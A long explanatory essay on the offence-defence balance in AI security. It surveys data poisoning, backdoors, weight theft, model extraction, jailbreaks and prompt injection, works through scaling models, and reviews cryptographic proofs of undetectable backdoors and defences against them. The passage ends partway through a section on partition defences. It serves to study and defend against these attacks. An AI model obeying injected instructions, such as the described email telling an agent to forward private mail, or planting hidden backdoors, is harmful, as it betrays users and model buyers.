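# Do attackers or defenders have the advantage in securing AI systems?

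## What is attacked, by whom, and what an advantage would mean

AI security is the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It grew out of work on spam filters. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could add harmless words to their messages to evade filters that learn from examples. Within a few years others had shown how to corrupt the examples themselves. The field now also covers large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing, and agents, which are programs that let such a model browse the web, run code or send email for a user. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

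Attacks on AI systems differ from attacks that use AI. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email is attacking the person who receives it, and much of the writing on AI and cyber conflict concerns this second kind of attack. The two overlap when someone uses AI to attack a company that trains or hosts models. An AI tool that finds software flaws can help a thief steal a model, or help the company fix the flaws first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that such tools can help both attackers and defenders.

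Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish ordinary break-ins to the computers that run models from attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and they cover only the latter. Someone trying to steal a copy of a model could use either, so a comparison of attackers and defenders has to include both.

### From training data to agent

A company building a language model first collects text, most of it from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). No staff could read that much, and strangers wrote nearly all of it. *Data poisoning* means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and put different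 content there before anyone downloads it. Publishers can counter this by issuing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the original files that downloaders can check their copies against.

A poisoner may want the model to perform badly in general or only on one topic. Poisoning can also plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Tests that lack the trigger will not reveal the backdoor, but the attacker must control both part of the training data and the later input that carries the trigger.

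The real poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe all targeted systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with users, and spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. An attacker who poisons a language model trained on a fixed dataset gets less feedback and has to wait longer for it.

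Developers train a model in stages, first on the bulk text, then on a much smaller set of good human-written answers, and then on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. An attacker can poison the data at each stage, and the later stages often rely on many outside contributors. Attackers can also use a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software, data or model files that the target gets from others. Any software firm risks using a tampered code library, but AI developers also download trained models to build on, and an attacker can offer a useful model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive further training by the recipient, even training meant to make the model safe.

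Training leaves the company with a file of *model weights*, the numbers the model learned. Anyone who has the file can run the model without having paid to train it and can alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests. *Weight theft* means taking that file, by intrusion or through an insider. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct routes of attack.

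*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, argues that weights are nevertheless easier to guard than the know-how used to create them. A company can keep a file of weights on a few isolated servers, but its research methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff, and a short conversation can reveal them. Stolen know-how is of little use, though, to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to act on it.

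The company can now publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access through an interface. If it sells access, some customers may use their queries to copy the model. *Model extraction* means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it, without breaking into the machines that hold it. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones, and distilling someone else's model without permission is a form of extraction. A host can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a motivated attacker with enough resources can get round these measures.

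Other customers want to mislead the model. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a model misreads it. The classic example is a stop sign altered so that a vision system takes it for a speed-limit sign. A similar attack on language models is the *jailbreak*, a prompt that obtains answers the developer has trained the model to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, and search programs find others by trying strings of characters until the model begins to comply.

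Finally, another firm builds the model into an agent that reads web pages and email. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data together as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker has typed into an ordinary form. An email could contain an order to forward the user's private mail, or to send the same email to every contact, which would spread it like a computer worm. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The harm grows with the agent's powers, since a misled chatbot may produce a false summary, while a misled agent can send files away or run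 hostile code.

### What the attacker can see

Many of these attacks are easier when the attacker can inspect more of the model. An attacker with *white-box access* can see the weights, and so can calculate how each small change to an input will change the output. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and recommend white-box tests to find out how well a defence holds up against a worst-case adversary. An attacker with *black-box access* can only send queries and read the replies, which any paying customer can do. Some attackers fall in between, such as one who knows a model's design but not its weights.

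Keeping the weights secret gives a defender only limited protection. An attacker can use white-box methods to develop attack strings on an openly published model, and those strings can also work on a closed one. An attacker can also copy a closed model through extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) collects cases in which one attack makes another easier, along with an exception in which a backdoor made later extraction less effective. It reports that a copied model helps an attacker construct adversarial inputs and recover training data. A company that bases its spending on protection against extraction only on lost sales will therefore tend to underestimate what a copy is worth to an attacker.

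### Who attacks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers by the size of the operation they can mount against one target. The scale comes from RAND's earlier report on model weights, and its figures are approximate upper limits for each class.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One person, several days | $1,000 | No tools in place, no access |
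| Lone professional hacker | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access |
| Criminal group or industrial spies | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Large attack infrastructure, no access |
| Insider | Far fewer resources than a criminal group | Far below $1 million | Access to sensitive material |
| State, standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
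| State, top priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades |

The budgets span a factor of a million, so saying that a defence "works" means little without naming the attacker. The leading cyber powers can run the $10 million kind of operation more than 100 times a year, but the largest kind only a handful of times. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal groups because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures overlap only in part. A senior researcher, unlike a criminal, already has access, so the defender has to limit what each person can reach.

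This scheme has no separate class for rival companies and covers them only as industrial espionage. That is a serious gap for extraction, because a rival can buy access like any other customer and already has the computers and engineers to turn a few million answers into a competing product. A hobbyist could collect some of the same answers but would have little use for them. The scheme also fits prompt injection poorly, because anyone can put up a web page and the attack may cost less than $1,000.

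### Three meanings of advantage

The relation between attackers and defenders is usually called the *offence-defence balance*, a term from military studies. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For AI, the balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed once with what a defender must spend to prevent it. This is the most common meaning of "advantage" and the easiest to quantify.

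Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, put the idea in a more general form. Let A be what the attacker spends, D what the defender spends, and F(A, D) the degree of success the attacker can then expect. Choose a level of success, S\*, that would satisfy the attacker. Their measure is

R(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S\*)

A higher R means an easier attack. If a defender has spent $3 million and an attacker needs $1 million to succeed, R is 3. F is an expected degree of success, so the measure also applies to attacks that work only some of the time, as most attacks on models do.

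Written this way, the balance depends on D, so it can change when both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term *scaling* for how R changes as D grows. In their example of a border wall, half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, while a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. A defender can therefore be losing at today's level of spending and still come out ahead if both budgets double. But the defender has to spend the money, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cautions that many companies may not.

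The order of moves can also give one side an advantage. Military writers have mostly discussed the benefit of striking first, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat as a separate concept and set aside. In AI security, it is often more useful to respond last, after seeing what the other side has chosen. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very strong, then fail quickly against attacks their inventors had not foreseen.

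Whether the attacker or the defender can respond last depends on the attack. Someone who poisons training data has to act before training, and the developer can still filter the data before using it. A jailbreaker acts after the model is released, and the host of a closed model can then patch it. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot patch the copies already on other people's machines.

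These meanings can conflict, as a hypothetical example shows. A developer keeps copies of its weights on ten machines, and securing each machine costs $1 million. If it spends $5 million, it secures five machines, and a thief can steal the weights from one of the others for $100,000, so R is 50. If it doubles its spending to $10 million, it secures all ten, the cost of the cheapest theft rises to $4 million, and R falls to 2.5.

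The attacker still has the advantage on price, since the theft costs less than half of what the defence did. The defender has the advantage on scaling, because a thief who also doubled his budget, to $200,000, now gets nothing. The attacker has the advantage on last response, because the developer cannot take back a file once a thief has copied it. Analysts could therefore reach different verdicts about this one company and all be right, depending on which measure they used.

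The decision to attack also depends on how much the attacker values the goal. Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017) examines Stuxnet, the malicious software with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. By her estimate, it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. Yet both sides valued the programme at much more than either had spent. An attack can therefore be worth making even if it costs the attacker more than the defender, which matters for model weights if a state wants them badly enough. Slayton concludes that the balance between offense and defense is meaningful only for a specific operation, with specific goals, between specific adversaries.

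*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) contains a more sceptical argument that deciding which side is ahead may not be very useful, because the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. That is a fair objection to a single verdict on all of cyberspace, but it has less force for a company with a fixed security budget. To decide whether to spend its next million dollars on filtering training data, watching for copying or locking down servers, the company needs to know whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in each area.

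### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical proofs give the widest conclusions because they cover every attack that fits their assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But real attackers need not keep to those assumptions, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind modern cryptography often relies on. Controlled experiments can isolate causes and measure an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a stated test. However, a low rate may mean a strong defence or a half-hearted attack, and papers often use such different methods that nobody can compare their results. Field observation, as when a company studies the traffic on its own service, captures what attackers do when real money is at stake, but it misses whatever the company failed to notice, and outsiders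 can rarely check it. A case report on a single breach proves that a route exists and can trace it step by step, but it doesn't show how often the route works, because victims who never noticed or never went public aren't counted. Surveys and expert judgement can cover matters that leave no public record, such as espionage by states, but they measure belief. For example, the Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ratings of which attacks are feasible for whom rest largely on the opinions of 20 specialists.

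## Arguments from cost and strategy

The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one way in, while defenders have to close every one. In March 2017 the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in some open-source software it used. Its staff patched their systems within days but missed one old web application. Two months later intruders came in through it and took the records of about 148 million Americans. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Equifax took another 76 days to notice them.

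Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) argued that intruders face the reverse problem, because they leave many traces and the defender needs to notice only one to start a response. The more machines an intruder takes over, the more likely someone is to notice. Slides from the security company Splunk (2022) add that an attack happens over time in a sequence of steps, and the attacker has to stay hidden through all of them.

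Suppose, hypothetically, that an intrusion takes six steps and the defender has a 20% chance of catching each. Only about 26% of intrusions would go undetected (0.8^6). But this assumes the six chances are independent, and if nobody reads the logs, the defender loses all six. Bejtlich concedes that detection depends on how much the security team can see, which is often outside its control because it doesn't own the computers. Detection also has to come in time, since a company that spots a thief the day after the weights have left its network has still lost them.

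It therefore matters how many steps an attacker has to take where the defender can watch. Someone stealing weights has to get in, find the file, gain permission to read it and move a very large amount of data out. Someone extracting a model repeats one step many thousands of times, and every query passes through the host's logs, though each may look like an honest customer's. A jailbreak can be a single message, and a prompt injection can be a single web page. Someone poisoning training data plants it on another person's website before the developer collects it, so the developer's logs don't record the attack. Bejtlich's reply is therefore strong for weight theft and fair for extraction, but weak for the other attacks.

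### Cheap attempts, and a service that has to stay open

Attackers can also fail many times and still succeed. If one jailbreak attempt in a hundred works, another invented figure, a program that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Failed attacks can also take up defenders' time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a language model can write a plausible but false report of a security flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to dismiss it. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in proposed software fixes, in which the attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defense. That figure is second-hand and covers only one kind of attack, so it is weak evidence about the cost of others.

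The reply is that the defender decides how many attempts an attacker gets. A company that hosts a model keeps the logs and can close accounts. If it closes an account after ten failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to about 10%, and the attacker has to pay for more accounts. Makers of well-defended software have long tried to raise attackers' costs in this way. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains in *The zero-days are numbered* that it never expected to eliminate every usable flaw. It tried to make attacks so expensive that only someone with a practically unlimited budget could afford one, and even they would hesitate to use it, because using a secret flaw risks revealing it.

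An attacker can usually study the defence before choosing a method. This helps, but outsiders see only part of a system and have to probe it to learn the rest, which can expose them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so an agent's failed attempts to use its tools may be an early warning. The defender can then change the system, and the attacker has to start learning again.

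The argument that defenders are constrained by having customers is harder to rebut. In an invented example, a host has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to people copying its model. Its detector catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it catches 90 copiers and accuses about 10,000 honest customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar tradeoff within models. Techniques that make a machine-learning system harder to deceive often make it less accurate, because they stop it from using some patterns that help it predict. An antivirus program hardened in this way may be worse at recognising new viruses. Attackers don't face these tradeoffs because they have no service to maintain.

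### What happens when both sides spend more

These arguments compare the two sides at one level of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe's work on scaling, which treats the balance as something that shifts as budgets grow, also includes a model of the search for *zero days*, software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and the defender can each expect to find. If both search at random, and neither finds more than N, the expected number of zero days is

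A × (N − D) / N

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days, or flaws the defender has not found. The expected number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first because they rarely find the same flaws. Eventually the defender has found nearly all of them, so most of what the attacker finds is already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and also find it in ground invasions, where a growing army eventually covers the whole front.

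They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. Full coverage of a point must stop attacks there. The defender must be able to afford full coverage everywhere. Until coverage is complete, the attacker must be able to find the gaps. The overall attack must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about full coverage. In a simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow from the military literature, an attacker fires A missiles and a ship fires D interceptors. Each interceptor has a chance P of stopping its target, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

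Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, D/A stays the same but the number of hits doubles. With one interceptor per missile and P at 90%, an attack with ten missiles gets one past the defences on average, and an attack with a thousand gets 100 past them. The defender could reduce the number of hits by firing more interceptors at each missile, but it would then have to add interceptors faster than the attacker adds missiles.

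Both models count expected successes. A thief who needs only one way in cares more about the chance of finding at least one, and another invented example shows how that chance scales. A system has 20 weaknesses. The attacker finds each with probability p = 0.05, and the defender fixes each first with probability q = 0.5. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable weakness is

1 − (1 − p(1 − q))^20

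which comes to about 40%. Now let both sides multiply their effort by k, so that p = 1 − 0.95^k and q = 1 − 0.5^k. The last column changes one thing: the defender cannot fix two of the 20 weaknesses, whatever it spends.

| Effort on both sides | Attacker finds each | Defender fixes each first | Chance of a usable weakness | The same, if two cannot be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3% | 29% | 30% | 31% |
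| Starting level | 5% | 50% | 40% | 43% |
| Double | 10% | 75% | 39% | 48% |
| Four times | 19% | 94% | 21% | 46% |
| Eight times | 34% | 99.6% | 3% | 57% |

If the defender can fix everything, the attacker's chance of success rises, levels off and then falls sharply, as Garfinkel and Dafoe would predict. With two permanent weaknesses, it dips slightly at four times the effort, while the defender is still fixing the other 18, and then rises again. At eight times the effort it is 57%, almost all of it from the two permanent weaknesses. At 16 times it reaches 81%, and further spending on fixes barely helps the defender.

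### Which weaknesses can a developer patch?

A small share of permanent weaknesses can thus reverse the long-run result. For AI systems, the central question is which weaknesses a developer can patch like software bugs and which are inherent in learning from untrusted data or answering queries.

Developers can fix ordinary bugs in the servers that hold a model. They can also reduce the number of employees who can read the weights, although at least one person needs access. Weight theft therefore looks closer to the fourth column of the table than to the fifth, at least if the defender has the budget.

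Poisoning gives both attackers and defenders some advantages. A developer can check downloads against their hashes, delete a bad page once someone has found it, and retrain the model. But the next version will still learn from text that strangers wrote, and cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors.

David C rejects the comparison that Vassilev and colleagues drew between prompt injection and SQL injection. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection with a *parameterised query*, which tells the database in advance which part of a request is data, so the database never runs that part as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives everything as one run of text. Developers can train it to give less weight to instructions inside documents, or mark the documents as data, and both make attacks harder.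 But David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

A filter of this kind resembles the missile defence because it stops some share of hostile messages, so more get through as more are sent. He himself compares language models to a "confused deputy", a program with special powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he regards language models as inherently confusable.

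Even a proper fix can take a long time to spread. According to David C, SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and safer methods became the default only after a decade of breaches. He fears the pattern will repeat as firms build language models into most of their applications, this time with no proper fix to adopt.

Extraction attacks copy a model by collecting its answers, the same answers the host sells to customers. The host can ration answers, charge more for them or remove details that only a copier would need, but it can't withhold all useful material from copiers without also withholding it from customers. It is harder to tell from theory alone whether attackers or defenders have the advantage with adversarial examples and jailbreaks. Developers can train a model to resist the attacks they know, but only experiments can show whether that training blocks a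 whole class of attacks or just the examples the model was trained on.

An unpatchable weakness needn't lead to disaster, because the defender can limit what an attacker gains from it. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to forward a user's private mail, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to forward it either. The injection may still work, but the attacker gets little from it. The restriction makes agents less useful, since many people want an agent so that it can read their email and act on it. David C accepts that the remaining risk is too high for some systems, and he suggests that these may be poor uses for a language model.

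### How far to trust the scaling argument

The worked example assumes that each side searches independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe make the same assumption and note that the defender does better without it, because two people using similar tools tend to find similar flaws. If the defender still fixes half of all weaknesses, but 80% of those the attacker would find, the chance of a usable weakness at the starting level of effort falls from 40% to 18%.

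There is little evidence on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders found, so fixing them did little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe judge that the best later study supports him without settling the matter. AI may make overlap more common if everyone searches with a handful of similar models. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the public record of Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic and its partners use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. He counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases show that searches do overlap, but they are too few to show how often an attacker and a defender would find the same flaw.

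The example also treats finding and fixing vulnerabilities as one step, but the two became separate in 2026. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them in a single release. It concluded that a browser's defects are finite and that defenders could soon find them all, which is Garfinkel and Dafoe's high-effort case. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

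Many defenders cannot patch flaws as fast as they learn of them. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had disclosed to them. The count was early and probably missed some unannounced fixes, but several maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow its disclosures. Companies repairing their own code with a different Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That count isn't limited to serious flaws, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the argument that being able to defend a system depends largely on owning it.

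The backlog remained after five months. Garrity counted 26,153 claimed discoveries, and Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Both figures are below 2% of the total, although many of the discoveries still awaited human checking and some would turn out to be false. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complains that outsiders have to trust data the company hasn't disclosed. The low number of fixes is more believable than most company statistics because it doesn't make the programme look good.

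Developers also keep adding new flaws. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, replaces the fixed stock of weaknesses with a pool that refills as programmers release new code. Repairs keep up only while real flaws are found more slowly than staff can fix them. A team that learns of ten a month and can fix 30 could cope with a threefold increase in discovery, but not with a tenfold one (the numbers are again invented). Mozilla warns that if AI writes code too complex for people to understand, bugs may multiply as fast as the tools that find them.

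Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems in which discovery ran at eight times its normal speed. For a network built around a few hubs, the risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with the network divided so that break-ins cannot spread, and 0.62 with both. These results contradict the suggestion in the paper's abstract that dividing such networks may do more good than faster repair. The figures come from assumed parameters, not field data, so they are a better guide to which quantities matter than to how large the risks are. A mathematical model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) supports the general point that the slower of discovery and patching sets the limit. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defence, and discovery still falls behind.

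The assumption that effort grows equally on both sides may be the one most generous to defenders. If the attacker in the worked example multiplies its effort by four and the defender's effort stays the same, the chance of a usable weakness rises from 40% to 86%. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) runs a similar comparison and also finds many more open weaknesses when only the attacker uses AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives reasons to expect this imbalance at ordinary firms, citing a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Leading AI developers have more money and expertise than the typical firm in that survey, but many of the companies that build agents on their models may not.

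Finally, an attacker may need more than one weakness. Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, a walled-off process, so an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. If the attacker in the worked example needs any two usable weaknesses, the initial 40% chance of success drops to 9%. A developer can likewise protect its model weights with several barriers. Layering defences is harder when the attack is in a message that the model has to read to do its job.

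### Publishing the weights

The arguments so far apply when the defender controls the system. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much of that control but gains some help from outsiders, who can inspect the model, test it in ways the developer didn't think of and report what they find. Attackers can inspect it too. People have debated for decades whether publishing software's source code helps attackers or defenders more, and Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the evidence as inconclusive.

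Flaws are harder to fix in a published model, though, than in an open-source browser, whose users have every reason to install a fix once a researcher reports a hole. Suppose a researcher finds that a few days of further training will strip a published model of its refusals. The developer can release a sturdier version but cannot recall the old one, and attackers who want a model without refusals will keep it.

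Most replies to the case for the attacker also fail once a model's weights are published. Nobody can ban a person who runs the model on their own computer or see their failed attempts. An attacker can try a million jailbreaks this way and then use the successful ones on a hosted product built on the same model. The firm that runs the product can still restrict what its agent may do, monitor its logs and replace the model with a newer one.

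Open models give defenders some benefits that closed models don't. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people can adapt an open model to detect malicious activity as well as to produce harmful content. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to a supplier. Defenders also don't need to protect a published model's weights from theft, because the weights are already public.

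Corsi and colleagues contrast the language model BLOOM, which its makers released with open weights and code, with GPT-4, which OpenAI offered first to approved developers and then to a wider public. A staged release lets the developer watch for misuse, change course, and still publish the weights later. Once the weights are public, the protections in downloaded copies stay fixed while attackers keep learning. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where only the attacker's effort grows.

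## What can be proved about attack and defence

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in a model that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. In their example, a bank pays a supplier to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the supplier has kept a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The supplier can then sell these changes to applicants.

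### How to hide a backdoor

The simpler of the two constructions uses *digital signatures*, which people normally use to prove who sent a message. Only the owner of a secret key can produce a valid signature for any message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

The supplier treats part of each loan application as a message and the remaining digits as a possible signature on it. It adds a signature-checking routine to the classifier. Ordinary applications fail the check, and the classifier handles them normally. When the supplier wants an application approved, it signs the message part and writes the signature into the remaining digits. The signature passes the check, and the routine overrides the classifier's decision.

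To discover the backdoor by testing, the bank would have to find an input on which the honest and altered classifiers disagree, which amounts to forging a signature. Studying earlier frauds doesn't help, because a signature on one application is useless on another.

This guarantee covers only a bank with black-box access. A bank that could inspect the classifier's workings might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise. Even then, the bank couldn't produce an input that would pass the check. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

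Their other construction gives a white-box guarantee, meaning that even a bank with the weights and the training data cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. The supplier runs exactly the training program the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but adding the key to an input reverses the classifier's decision. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

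The cryptographic assumptions are about as safe as any in computing, but the white-box proof covers only small, unusual networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. A language model has many layers, and its developer trains them all. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training.

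The black-box proof applies much more widely, because the supplier can add a signature check to any classifier. A firm that rents a model through an interface can only test it from outside, so the proof fits its situation well. A firm that downloads the weights can inspect them, but it would have to recognise the check among billions of numbers. Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

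The buyer could also train the model a little more, hoping to damage the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail too. A supplier can convert any network into one that is a layer deeper, gives identical answers and doesn't change under *gradient descent*, the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces error. However, a buyer who noticed that further training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

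### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on a 1980s idea for getting correct answers from a faulty program.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be right. An attacker who corrupts the program's answer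 to one particular sum achieves very little, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

The same trick works on a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as one close to a linear formula. For example, a house price might rise by a fixed amount per square metre and per bedroom. To check the model's answer for one house, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, asks the model about those instead, and extends the line through the two answers to the original house. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. An attacker could defeat the method only by corrupting the model's answers on a large share of all possible inputs, which a quick accuracy test would reveal.

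The method takes less work than training a new linear model, because the data needed for training grows with the number of variables and the number of questions doesn't. However, it can magnify small errors in the model's answers in proportion to the number of variables. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomial formulas and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

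They also prove that no such method can work for every task. If the right answer for one input can't be used to work out the right answer for another, asking the model about other inputs doesn't help, and the defender might as well train a new model. The method also assumes that typical inputs are spread evenly over the possible ones. Nobody has shown that the correct continuation of a piece of text follows the kind of pattern these proofs require. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that the method would work on today's language models, though they do show that an undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent.

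### What poisoned data cannot do

In both of the 2022 constructions, the attacker builds the model or controls the program that trains it. An attacker who can only plant text on the web has far less power, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot, in general, create a backdoor with the same protection.

A poisoner has to teach the model a rule for recognising the trigger, using only examples of bad behaviour with the trigger and normal behaviour without it. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoned model won't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work. The poisoner therefore can't create a working backdoor whose rule nobody can reconstruct.

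Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 trigger examples, the poisoned models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The poisoned models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

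He also tried three kinds of trigger from earlier research that are harder to spot than a fixed phrase: a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Attackers averaged between 79% and 90%, and defenders between 80% and 88%. These triggers were designed to evade particular detectors, but they gave no protection against a defender with enough examples.

This helps a real developer only if it has full access to the model, which a company has for its own models, and representative examples of inputs with and without the trigger. A developer that doesn't know its model has a backdoor will have no examples of the trigger. Kaneko tested one way round this problem, a program that searches a poisoned model for inputs likely to set off the bad behaviour. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings of text, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect information.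 When it required ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The test also favoured the defender, because the search program was told exactly which output the attacker wanted, which a real developer would have to guess.

The theorem also doesn't cover poisoned examples that an attacker has specially optimised to carry a secret. Even so, it considerably narrows the threat from undetectable backdoors, which are mainly a danger to firms that use models or training software from someone they can't trust. Searching for backdoors is difficult for a developer that trains its own model on web text, but cryptography doesn't make it impossible.

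### Outvoting the poisoner

A developer can also try to stop poisoning from working without detecting it. A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents one where the limit is the number of training examples an attacker adds or removes.

The developer uses a hash of each example's contents to assign it to one of k parts of the training data, then trains a separate model on each part. The k models vote on how to classify each new input. An attacker who adds one example therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote on each input.

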